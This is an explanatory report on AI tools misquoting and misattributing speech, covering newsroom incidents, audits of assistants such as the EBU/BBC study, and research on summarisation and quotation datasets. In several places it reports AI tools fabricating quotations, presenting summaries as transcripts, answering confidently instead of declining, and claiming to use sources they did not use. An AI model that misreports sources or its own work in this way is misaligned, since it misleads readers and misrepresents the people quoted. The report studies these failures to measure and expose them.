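The memo is worded as a periodic reminder and does not mention Poilievre. It is an odd response to his case, because the reporter who misquoted him was a bureau chief, not a freelancer. The newspaper also declined to tell Cyca whether its articles may include AI-generated text that someone has checked.

In May 2026 a journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier *Berlingske* article. The tool never received that article and made up its results. The newspaper removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist. *Berlingske*'s rules allowed AI for research and summaries but not for writing articles, and required a journalist to process whatever a tool produced. Its editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said both rules had clearly been broken.

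### Whether to blame the writer or the tool

In his statement to *The New York Times*, Rosenbaum took "full responsibility". He later told *The Atlantic*, with an expletive, that ChatGPT had ruined the book, according to Miller's Book Review's *The Wrong Fight over AI and Writing*. The review rejects that excuse because authors misattributed quotations long before chatbots existed, and a conscientious author checks the sources. Rosenbaum plans to keep using AI. In Futurism's *Just Can't Get Enough*, he promises to be "much more suspicious" of its output but calls it "magical".

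OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts more of the blame on the tool, attributing the errors to a malfunction. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

Cyca thinks the publisher shares the blame. *The New York Times* dropped a freelance reviewer, Alex Preston, whose AI tool had copied from a *Guardian* review, but treated its own bureau chief's mistake as an oversight. She argues that firing a freelancer lets a newspaper look strict without examining its own practices. Pixel Envy asks why such a wealthy newspaper did not have an editor check the quotation.

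Cyca also compares the false Poilievre quotation to the case of Jayson Blair, who left the same newspaper in 2003 after making up details in his reporting. Readers were deceived in both cases, but the comparison is less fair to Stevis-Gridneff, because Blair knew his details were false and nothing suggests that she knew the quotation was.

The toolmaker deserves some of the blame in the Poilievre case because, according to the newspaper, the tool presented its summary as a transcript, beside a link to a video. A clearly labelled summary would have been much less dangerous. But everyone in these four cases wrote about public affairs or technology for a living, and Edwards and Rosenbaum specialised in AI, so they had good reason to check. Edwards also had the original text in front of him. The writers and publishers are therefore mainly responsible for what they printed.

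### Why the cases do not give an error rate

Tobitt's list had 33 entries by mid-October 2026, going back to January 2023. Only four are mainly about quotations that an AI tool got wrong: the Poilievre, Ars Technica, Vandermeersch and *Berlingske* cases. Most of the others are about invented authors, AI-written articles or chatbot instructions left in the text.

*Science* magazine removed an article in September 2026 after learning that its author had impersonated a real journalist and had apparently used AI. Two of the article's quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. They may well be genuine, but readers would have assumed that the speakers had said them to the article's author.

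The list is also incomplete. It leaves out Rosenbaum's book, which is not journalism, and a Wyoming case that Fortune (2024) reported. In that case, newspaper reporter CJ Baker became suspicious of a competitor's AI-assisted stories partly because quotations from the state's governor seemed slightly off.

Even a complete list of published errors would leave out false quotations that an editor caught before publication or that nobody noticed. It would also omit how often writers used AI to find quotations and got them right. Four cases could come from a hundred uses of AI or from a million, so they are almost no help in estimating how often the tools fail.

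Vandermeersch's blog is the only one of the four cases where the number of affected items can be compared with a total. About 28% of his posts contained suspect quotations, but this is a share of posts rather than quotations, and it comes from one man who worked from summaries. *The New York Times* reviewed only parts of Rosenbaum's book and did not report how many quotations those parts contained.

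The known cases are probably not typical either. Swisher is well known and saw at once that the passage did not sound like her. McIntyre's false fragment was close to his real views, and he might never have objected if a reporter had not asked. Cyca suggests that some misquoted people may not want to challenge a powerful newspaper, especially journalists who hope to work for it. Even the Poilievre quotation was discovered only because a reader went through a month of his speeches, which few people would do for a remark that sounded so much like him.

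## Audits of quotations in live AI assistants

Unlike the published cases, an audit can give an error rate, because the auditors choose the questions in advance and check every answer. In the study that the EBU and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists found that 12% of the answers containing quotations had significant problems with those quotations.

### How the broadcasters tested the assistants

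The 22 broadcasters came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. They tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which the EBU thought most people were likely to use. The project team chose 30 core questions from real searches, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Some broadcasters added questions about local news.

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put every question to each assistant in a new chat. They began with a request to use their own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Many of them normally try to block AI assistants from reading their websites, but lifted those blocks for the test.

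Then 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They compared full and partial quotations with the cited source, and checked whether the answer named the right speaker. They could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams at the broadcasters reviewed every significant issue, and the central team made a further check.

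The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers to the core questions. Sourcing problems, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim, were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracies (20%) and missing context (14%).

### Significant and minor quotation errors

Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation. The percentages below are calculated from the EBU's published counts of answers with each rating.

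| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) | 99 (34%) | 29 (10%) |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) | 158 (60%) | 11 (4%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) | 192 (62%) | 6 (2%) |
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) | 134 (71%) | 5 (3%) |
| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) | 583 (55%) | 51 (5%) |

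The 12% figure excludes minor errors. With those included, the journalists found quotation errors in 40% of the answers that contained quotations. The Associated Press would probably object to many of the minor errors too, since it forbids its reporters to alter quotations at all.

Copilot made the fewest significant errors partly because it quoted less: 28% of its answers contained a quotation, versus 43% of Gemini's. About one in 84 of all Copilot answers had a significant quotation problem, compared with about one in 11 of all Gemini answers. An assistant can therefore reduce the risk of such problems by paraphrasing.

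These figures count answers rather than quotations, so an answer with several faulty quotations counts only once. Perplexity's answer to a BBC question about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham had three. The rating also combines invented quotations, altered ones and misattributions, so the 12% doesn't show how often the assistants distorted something a person actually said.

The study has examples of each kind. Gemini quoted a description of Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", which was not in the source it cited. ChatGPT credited a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky. Perplexity, asked whether Turkey was in the EU, quoted an unnamed speaker as saying that "EU membership criteria remain unmet". The European Parliament had actually said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation", so the misquotation changed a statement about the EU's terms into one about Turkey's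 failure to meet them.

The share of answers with significant quotation problems ranged from 2% to 25% across broadcasters. Chance alone could produce most of that spread, because each set of answers contained only about 46 with quotations on average. The spread therefore does not show that the assistants quote better in some languages than in others.

### Trudeau's "stupid trade war"

The broadcaster Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT answered that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described Trump's measures as a "stupid trade war". According to Radio-Canada's evaluator, Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the evaluator thought the mistake probably came from those reports.

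If so, ChatGPT extended the quotation by two words. The outlets quoted only one word from Trudeau and added "trade war" themselves to explain what he was talking about. The mistake is easy to miss because the speaker, the subject and the striking adjective are all correct, and a web search for the phrase would probably find the same news reports.

The evaluator's explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without knowing which articles ChatGPT drew on. The model could also have shortened the real remark without relying on a headline. Radio-Canada translated its French answers and comments into English for the EBU report, so even the corrected quotation may not be Trudeau's exact words.

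The change barely altered the meaning, because Trudeau did call the policy stupid. It would almost certainly not be material under *Masson*. A newspaper would still have to correct the quotation, since he did not say the words in quotation marks.

### Missing context and missing speakers

The journalists rated context separately in every answer, whether or not it quoted anyone. They found significant problems with context in 14% of all answers. Copilot had the best result for quotations but the worst for context, with significant problems in 23% of its answers, compared with between 10% and 13% for the other three assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that Copilot's answers were too short to explain complex issues.

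The 14% includes many omissions that had nothing to do with speech, so it is not the share of quotations that the assistants took out of context. For example, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events. Researchers had examined only 29 of the 219 in detail, so the correct comparison was 25 out of 29. Other omissions did affect speakers. For example, Copilot used a Czech article about a radio debate on Chinese exports but reported only one of the two opposing views.

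Assistants can also lose a quotation's tone. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the assistant quoted one of the broadcaster's comedy segments as if it were serious reporting. It also added the words "non, non" to the quotation and linked to a video from another news organisation. Correcting the wording alone would still have left readers unaware that the speaker was joking.

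The journalists also scored whether answers separated opinion from fact and named the people who held the opinions, and they found significant problems in 6% of answers. Copilot presented the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra's praise of NATO as fact. Gemini told VRT that VRT's own news service had said the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia, but the claim came from Tom Simonts, a financial economist. Errors like these count as quotation errors only if the answer presents the words as a direct quotation. The assistants must therefore have misreported people's views more often than the quotation figure indicates, but the published totals do not show how far the categories overlap.

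### The BBC's earlier figure of 13%

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) reported the results the following February. The BBC gave the assistants access to its website and asked them to use its articles where possible. BBC journalists then reviewed the answers. They found that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited, according to Owen (2025) in Nieman Lab.

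The 13% and 12% error rates are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. The BBC's 13% is a share of individual quotations from its own articles. The later study's 12% is a share of answers containing at least one quotation, from any source.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers about Ellen Varga, the made-up transport minister, with three quotations in each. If 12 of the answers contain one faulty quotation each, 12% of the answers are faulty but only 4% of the quotations. If 13% of the quotations are wrong and the errors occur at random, the share of answers with at least one error is much higher:

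1 − 0.87³ ≈ 34%

The later study also counted only significant problems in its 12%, whereas the BBC's figure covers altered quotations with no stated minimum severity. But the later study included quotations credited to the wrong speaker. Converting one figure into the other would require the number of quotations in each answer and the severity of each error.

Even in that first BBC report, the percentages cover different sets of answers. The BBC's journalists found significant issues in 51% of all the answers they reviewed. They also found that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*.

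The EBU compares the BBC's two rounds on some other measures, but not on quotations. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, and the share with context problems fell from 22% to 13%. Gemini improved most on accuracy, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

Two changes to the test make the size of the improvement uncertain. The BBC used some paid products in the first round and only free ones in the second, which probably made the second round harder. But for the second round the broadcasters had to agree on the core questions further in advance, so fewer questions concerned fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

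### Broadcasters as judges of their own material

The broadcasters had an interest in the results. They worry that assistants will take away their audiences, and their report calls for more control over how AI companies use their content. Radio-Canada belongs to a group that is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and it supplied the Trudeau example from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Hiding the assistants' names made it harder to favour one company over another, but the journalists still knew that they were rating AI. They did not rate answers by human reporters for comparison, and the EBU gives no figure for how often two journalists would have agreed on an answer's rating.

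This matters less for quotations than for context. Anyone with the article can check a quotation against it, but whether an answer gives "sufficient context" is a matter of judgement. Raters also had to judge whether an error was minor or significant, which determined whether a faulty quotation counted towards the 12%. The journalists had an advantage over outside raters because they worked in the language of the answers and knew their own organisations' reporting, but checking a single answer could still take them hours.

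The request to use a broadcaster's own sources is a bigger problem, because few ordinary users would begin a question that way. The broadcasters included it to see how assistants treated their content. In 87 of the 128 answers with significant quotation problems, at least one problem occurred where the assistant cited the broadcaster that asked the question. That share would probably have been lower without the request.

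The request may also have made Gemini look worse. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, often with phrases such as "according to Radio France" and no matching link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini may have been naming broadcasters to satisfy the request without using their content. But directing assistants to professional news and lifting the technical blocks could have reduced errors. The broadcasters did not collect a second set of answers to the same questions without the request, which would have shown its effect.

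The study's questions also limit what it can show about public figures. None of the core questions that the EBU names is about what somebody said. The assistants quoted people in passing, while explaining tariffs or the war in Ukraine, and could use whichever quotations they found. An assistant has much less choice when someone asks for a minister's latest remarks on a particular subject. The *New York Times* reporter who misquoted Pierre Poilievre had made that kind of request, and the 12% figure may not apply to it.

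The study also left out Google's AI Overviews, which feature in several of the libel cases. When the project team tried them, the Overviews often did not appear for news questions.

### Finding the article behind an excerpt

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all.

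The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek reported error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The excerpts were easy to trace, because the researchers had picked only those for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. Some tools invented links or cited copies of the article on other websites. The tools seldom declined to answer, and the paid chatbots gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

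These figures do not measure misquotation. The researchers supplied the exact words, so the tools had no chance to change them, and the excerpts did not have to contain anyone's speech. Some of the publishers blocked the tools' web crawlers. A tool that complied with the block might have been unable to read the article, although it could still have reported this instead of guessing.

The test is more relevant to how readers check a quotation they already doubt. Someone who pastes Varga's supposed words into a chatbot to find their source needs the right article and date, and in early 2025 an ordinary search engine was a better choice for finding them.

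### Multiple-choice questions about the day's news

The newest of these tests measures whether chatbots can find facts in recent news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 questions to six chatbots between 9 and 22 February 2026. An AI model wrote the questions from each day's BBC News articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question had five possible answers, and the chatbots could search the web.

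The chatbots did well on questions about events that reporters had covered only hours earlier. Four got more than 90% of the answers right. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 with 95.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

A chatbot can get a perfect score on this test and still misquote people, because it only has to recognise the right option, even in the questions about exact quotations. For one question about a possible strike on Iran, Gemini 3 Pro correctly chose "Over the next 10 days" and supported its choice with a quotation from President Trump, but the wording of that quotation did not affect its score.

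Suzgun and colleagues also asked one day's questions without answer options. Accuracy fell from about 87% to 70–71%. This version did not test exact wording either, because the AI graders accepted paraphrases.

Of the chatbots' 1,497 errors, more than 70% arose because the chatbot found nothing useful or relied on a source with different details. In 67 cases it attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, in 27 it confused dates or periods, and in 23 it dropped or misused a qualifier. These three kinds, about 8% of the total, resemble the errors in reports of speech. That share is approximate because three AI judges sorted the errors and all agreed on only just over half of them. Answers that relied on a different source also often confused dates.

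When a chatbot could not find the article, it sometimes answered from general knowledge instead of giving the speaker's claim. Suzgun and colleagues call this "quote-attribution displacement". For example, a user who asks what share of night-train seats Varga said were empty might receive the railway's official figure. That figure could be correct even though Varga gave a different one.

The chatbots also seldom seemed to rely on the original reports. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini cited the BBC in at most 0.2% of their answers, although every question came from a BBC article. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, and these restrictions remained in place this time. Another outlet's report is often good enough for a date or a death toll, but it is less reliable for exact words because it may contain only a fragment or a paraphrase, as with Trudeau's remark.

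In a smaller test, the researchers put a false detail into questions about American news. One question credited the Heritage Foundation with a figure that came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. Grok 4 did best and GPT-5 worst, accepting the false detail 64% of the time. A chatbot could therefore confirm a user's mistake about who said something. The test used 100 questions per chatbot, all in English and from four days of news, so it doesn't establish how often this weakness misleads people in ordinary use.

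### Which versions the audits tested

The four audits tested different products over about 14 months and counted different things.

| Audit | When | Systems | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott | December 2024 | ChatGPT Enterprise with GPT-4o, Copilot Pro, standard Gemini, Perplexity Pro | Quotations from BBC articles that were altered or absent |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Published March 2025 | ChatGPT Search, Copilot, DeepSeek Search, Gemini, Grok-2, Grok-3 beta, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro | Wrong identifications of an article |
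| EBU | May and June 2025 | Free ChatGPT with GPT-4o, free Gemini with 2.5 Flash, free Copilot and Perplexity with unnamed default models | Answers with significant quotation problems |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini | Correct multiple-choice answers |

By the time the EBU and the BBC published their study, free ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. By December 2026, newer models had replaced the ones tested in all four audits, so the 12% describes free assistants in mid-2025. The ranking is also dated. Gemini had the most quotation errors in 2025, but later Gemini models took two of the top three places in the February 2026 test. That result is a good reason not to assume that Gemini is still the worst, but it does not prove that Gemini now quotes accurately, because the two tests measured different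 skills.

Current assistants probably misquote less often than earlier ones. They find the right article more reliably, which removes one cause of error, and the BBC's two rounds suggest that answers were already improving in other respects. But an assistant can still reword a sentence after finding it, and none of the newer results measures how often that happens.

Repeating the 2025 study with current assistants would answer the question more directly. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No second international round appears to have come out by early December 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 figures.

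Such audits are expensive to repeat because hundreds of journalists had to check answers by hand, and the models changed before the results came out. Elliott's report suggested that a regulator or research institute might be best placed to run regular tests, which would also avoid having broadcasters judge the use of their own work. The EBU wants AI companies to publish regular results for each language and market. The companies could test new versions sooner than broadcasters can, but they would have a stake in the results, so outsiders would need to see the questions and answers as well as the scores.

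## Tests in which the model is given the source document

When an assistant searches the web and misreports what a minister said, the error could come from the search or the writing. Researchers can separate these causes by giving the model the source documents. They then know what text it had and can check every sentence of its answer against that text. This works less well with large collections, because many tools still search the uploaded files and may miss the right passage.

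### Questions about the TikTok ban

Hagar and colleagues collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. In July and August 2025 they tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites the passages it relies on. Their five questions ranged from one about the main arguments for a ban to one about the arguments in a single court case, which also asked for page numbers for the testimony. They asked each tool every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, but skipped the largest set for ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One researcher then checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

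| Tool | Answers | Answers with an error | Average errors per faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |
| All three | 40 | 12 (30%) | 3 |

Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's better result to its citations. That is plausible, but with so few answers a gap this size could be chance, and the tools also differ in how they handle documents. The number of documents does not seem to explain the errors. For one question, the tools had to compare a court ruling with a *Washington Post* article. Both texts were in every set, and ChatGPT and Gemini made errors on the question however many other documents they had.

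Some errors were serious, such as when ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited never mentioned. Attribution drift, in which an answer reports an opinion without making clear who holds it, was more typical. For example, when a news article quoted a source's worries, the tools repeated them as their own conclusions. Sometimes they wrote "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. An answer about Ellen Varga, the made-up transport minister, might state that the night trains "are seen as" a poor use of public money, and a reporter could not tell whether the critic was the minister, an airline or a passengers' group.

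The questions may have encouraged the drift. Someone who asks for the main arguments for a ban wants a list, and a list can easily omit who made each argument. Hagar and colleagues do not count how many errors were of this kind, so the 30% is not the rate at which speakers were omitted.

### News summaries in AI browsers

A much larger study reached a more favourable conclusion. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet. In February and March 2026, they had each browser summarize the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets, which produced 41,331 summaries.

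The researchers had to check that each browser had received the article. Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary even when the page was blocked by a test to confirm that the visitor was human, and the researchers discarded more than 600 Chrome summaries for this reason.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored the rest in two steps. It first split each summary into sentences that made sense on their own, for example by replacing "she" with a name. It then compared each sentence with the article and labelled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Its labels matched human labels for 94% of a sample of 880 sentences.

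| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

Xia and colleagues also sorted the errors in the 880 sentences by hand. Of the 163 faulty sentences they found, only nine contained a made-up claim. Attribution errors were the largest group, with 51, or about 6% of all the sentences. That averages more than one for every two summaries, although some summaries may have had several.

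Many of these errors came from merging statements by different people and attributing the result to all of them. One article described expected immigration raids in Chicago. A rights advocate had mentioned about 200 agents and sweeps before dawn, while local officials had said only that they expected raids in several cities. The summary credited the details to "rights advocates and local officials". This made the details look better confirmed than they were, because officials appeared to have given them too.

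Xia and colleagues describe most of the inaccuracies as relatively minor. That is fair for a reader who wants the general story, but less fair to the officials, who never gave the figures. Not all 51 errors misreport speech, however, because the category also covers mistakes about who wrote or did something.

### What a supported sentence can leave out

A sentence can pass this kind of test and still misrepresent a speaker. Suppose an article prints Varga's whole answer to the committee: "The night trains are, in my view, a poor use of public money. If passengers come back this summer, I will keep them."

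| Sentence in the summary | Likely label | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Varga called the night trains a poor use of public money. | Supported | Her promise is missing |
| The night trains are a poor use of public money. | Supported or unverifiable, depending on the judge | Her opinion has become a fact |
| Varga and the prime minister called the night trains a poor use of public money. | Unverifiable | A second speaker has joined her |
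| Varga will keep the night trains. | Contradicted or unverifiable | Her condition is missing |

The instructions that Xia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 explain the first two rows. GPT-5.5 had to preserve attribution and hedging in the splitting step, so the scoring itself should not have removed a speaker whom the summary named. But a sentence counted as supported if the article supported every fact in it. That definition does not cover conditions the summary omitted or opinions it stated without attribution.

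The instructions also told the model to ignore references to an article's author. If a columnist argues that a tax will fail and the summary states that it will fail without naming the columnist, the omission might therefore not be penalized. Good agreement with human labels does not rule out this problem, because people who apply the same definition would probably accept the same omissions.

A judge that looks for such faults directly may still miss them. Ramnath and colleagues gave models a definition and examples of each type of error, then asked them to find those errors in conversation summaries. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on faulty and sound summaries, so guessing scores about 50%.

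| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | 71% | 73% |
| Something said presented as fact | 78% | 57% |
| Changed meaning | 55% | 52% |

Both judges were little better than chance at detecting a change in meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept such changes more readily than their annotators, who were fairly strict. The newer GPT-5.5 may do better, but its 94% agreement covers all sentences, most of which were sound, so it doesn't show how well the model detects changes in meaning.

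Models with similarly high shares of supported claims can still differ widely in the total severity of their invented claims. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025) tested small models that a newsroom can run on its own computers. On 64 documents about AI and the environment, 95% of the claims by Qwen 3 14B and 92% of those by GPT-OSS 20B had support in a cited passage. The researchers gave each invented claim between one and three points for severity. Qwen averaged under two points per report and GPT-OSS more than 22, often because it added documents and facts that it had not found in the collection.

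### Speakers in debates and meetings

Speakers in debates and meetings answer, interrupt and quote one another, whereas a news article usually introduces each speaker by name. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, gave three OpenAI models the transcripts of 20 meetings, including parliamentary ones, and asked questions that a participant might ask. An answer failed if it scored three or less out of five for either faithfulness or completeness. GPT-5.2-chat failed 5.2% of the time, GPT-4.1 10.1% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini 15.3%. The three most common faults were naming the wrong speaker, overconfident paraphrase and unjustified claims about quantity, which together made up more than 60% of the failures.

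The failure rates are probably too high for everyday questions, because the system that wrote the questions used each failure to generate more of the same kind. In a comparison, this method found failures in 7.1% of answers, against 2.9% for random questions. But the judge was GPT-5.2, a close relative of the best-scoring model, and it missed about a fifth of the failures in a separate check. Even so, the test suggests that a recent model with a transcript usually names the right speaker.

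Summaries of parliamentary debates have a different weakness, because they must leave out most of what politicians say. Cunningham and colleagues measured this in 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. For each speaker, a separate model read only the summary and extracted whatever it attributed to that person. A program then compared the extract with the original speech. In a check of 30 speakers, human experts judged 96% of the extractions accurate.

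An invented debate about spending on doughnuts shows why each speaker was scored separately. BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped the views of a supporter and an opponent, but only 0.62 to a correct paraphrase. When each speaker was scored separately, the swapped summary got 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. The paraphrase now ranks higher, but the gap is small for a summary that reverses two people's positions.

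GPT-5 covered early, middle and late speakers most evenly. The two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many of the middle speakers entirely. The Claude models covered speeches from left-of-centre parties more fully than those from other parties, mainly because they left out more of the other speeches, not because they misreported them. A summary might therefore contain no errors about a conservative member's speech but omit their best argument.

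In a later paper, *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) map which arguments support or attack each proposal, then check whether the summary preserves that balance. In one worked example, a summary omits every argument against a proposal that met mostly opposition in the debate. The proposal then appears to have support, even though each remaining statement could be accurate. The method does not check who made an argument, so it complements the speaker-by-speaker score. It also relies on a model to sort the arguments, and the one they used, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified only 68% of test pairs correctly.

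Models can also mistake which side a speaker is on. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) had models label statements by whether they expressed solidarity with migrants. Two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5, too often labelled statements by the Greens and the Left "anti-solidarity". Among the Llama mistakes that the researchers inspected, misattribution explained about 93% for the Greens and 94% for the Left, but a much lower share for the conservative CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD. Misattribution probably happens when a politician describes an opponent's view in order to attack it. This was a labelling task, but a summary that made the same mistake would credit politicians with the position they were arguing against.

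All these tests begin with a written record that names the speakers correctly, but many meeting assistants have to work out from a recording who is talking. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) points out that a missed word only loses information, whereas a word credited to the wrong person can give that person someone else's commitment. A model could summarise such a faulty transcript accurately and still misreport the speaker.

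### Why the results differ

In the TikTok study, Hagar and colleagues call ChatGPT and Gemini "effectively unusable for unsupervised reporting tasks", while Xia and colleagues call the summaries in their browser study broadly accurate. Much of the contrast comes from what they counted. Hagar and colleagues found at least one error in 30% of answers, whereas Xia and colleagues found that about 17% of sentences lacked full support. Roughly 73% of the browser summaries had at least one such sentence, so the browser result looks far worse than the TikTok one when whole summaries are counted.

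The browsers were not necessarily less accurate, because GPT-5.5 compared each sentence only with the article's text and could mark a true statement as unverifiable. Of the 163 faulty sentences in the hand-checked sample, 19 added accurate background and 19 used material from elsewhere on the page, such as a video's title. Without those 38, the share of faulty sentences would fall from about 19% to 14%. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that this kind of scoring can also penalise human writers, who often add background to help the reader.

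The tasks differed too. A browser summarises one article, whose reporter has already chosen the quotations and named the speakers. The TikTok questions required tools to combine rulings, hearings and news reports, and sometimes to compare them. Combining sources leaves more room for interpretation and more chances to separate an opinion from the person who expressed it. Length alone seems to matter less. Xia and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy for longer articles after allowing for other differences, though a long article is still much shorter than a parliamentary debate.

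Newer models probably account for some of the improvement, judging by the falling failure rates in the meeting test. But they still fall short of careful people. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material ranging from very long texts to European law. Human raters, who did not know which summaries were which, found the human ones more faithful to the source but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. A reader without the source can judge only coherence, so a summary that omits who said something may still seem better.

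## Datasets for finding and checking quotations

A quotation that appears without its source is harder to check than a summary of a known article, because a researcher must first find out where the quotation came from. Researchers have collected hundreds of millions of quotations, but mostly to study who gets quoted in the news rather than whether the quotations are accurate.

The collections serve three tasks. Suppose a newspaper quotes Ellen Varga, the fictional transport minister, as saying "The night trains are a waste of public money", when she said "a poor use of public money". Extraction means finding the quoted words in the article and linking them to Varga's name, which a program can do correctly even though the quotation is wrong. Verification means comparing the printed words with the committee's transcript, which would reveal the change. Judging distortion means deciding whether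 the new wording, or the omission of her promise to keep the trains if passengers return, misleads readers about what she meant.

### Quotations extracted from news articles

The largest collection is Quotebank. *Quote Erat Demonstrandum* (Vuković, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes it as 235 million unique quotations from 196 million English-language news articles published between September 2008 and April 2020. A program built on BERT, an early language model, attributed the quotations by ranking the people named in each article by how likely each was to be the speaker. It could also leave a quotation unattributed if none of them fitted. Quotebank also includes the text around each quotation.

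When several articles print the same quotation, Quotebank merges them into one entry and adds up the probabilities for each possible speaker. An article that clearly identifies the speaker can then make up for one that doesn't, but one confident mistake can outweigh several correct guesses. Suppose Varga is the real speaker, and two articles each give Varga 0.6 and the prime minister 0.4, while a third gives Varga 0.1 and the prime minister 0.9. Varga's total is 1.3 and the prime minister's is 1.7, so the merged entry names the prime minister. In 2022, Vuković and colleagues were still working on how to determine which person a speaker's name refers to.

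*DirectQuote* (Zhang and Liu, 2021) is a smaller collection of 10,279 direct quotations from 13 news outlets, labelled by crowd workers. At least three workers looked at each passage, and they could identify a specific speaker for 8,831 of the quotations. The labels show where the quotation starts and ends, which words name the speaker, and whether the speaker comes before or after the quotation. In a sample of a fifth of the passages, agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Most disagreements were about exactly which words named the speaker.

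Zhang and Liu's paper contains small errors. They report another 1,522 quotations without a valid speaker, which would bring the total to 10,353, but they give it as 10,279. They also list *The Star*, which supplied about a third of the articles they collected, as a Canadian newspaper, but the web address they give belongs to a Malaysian one.

DirectQuote includes only quotations that contain at least one full clause, so a fragment such as "reckless" would not qualify. It labels a speaker only if the speaker is an identifiable person, so quotations from an organisation or from "many" people have no speaker label.

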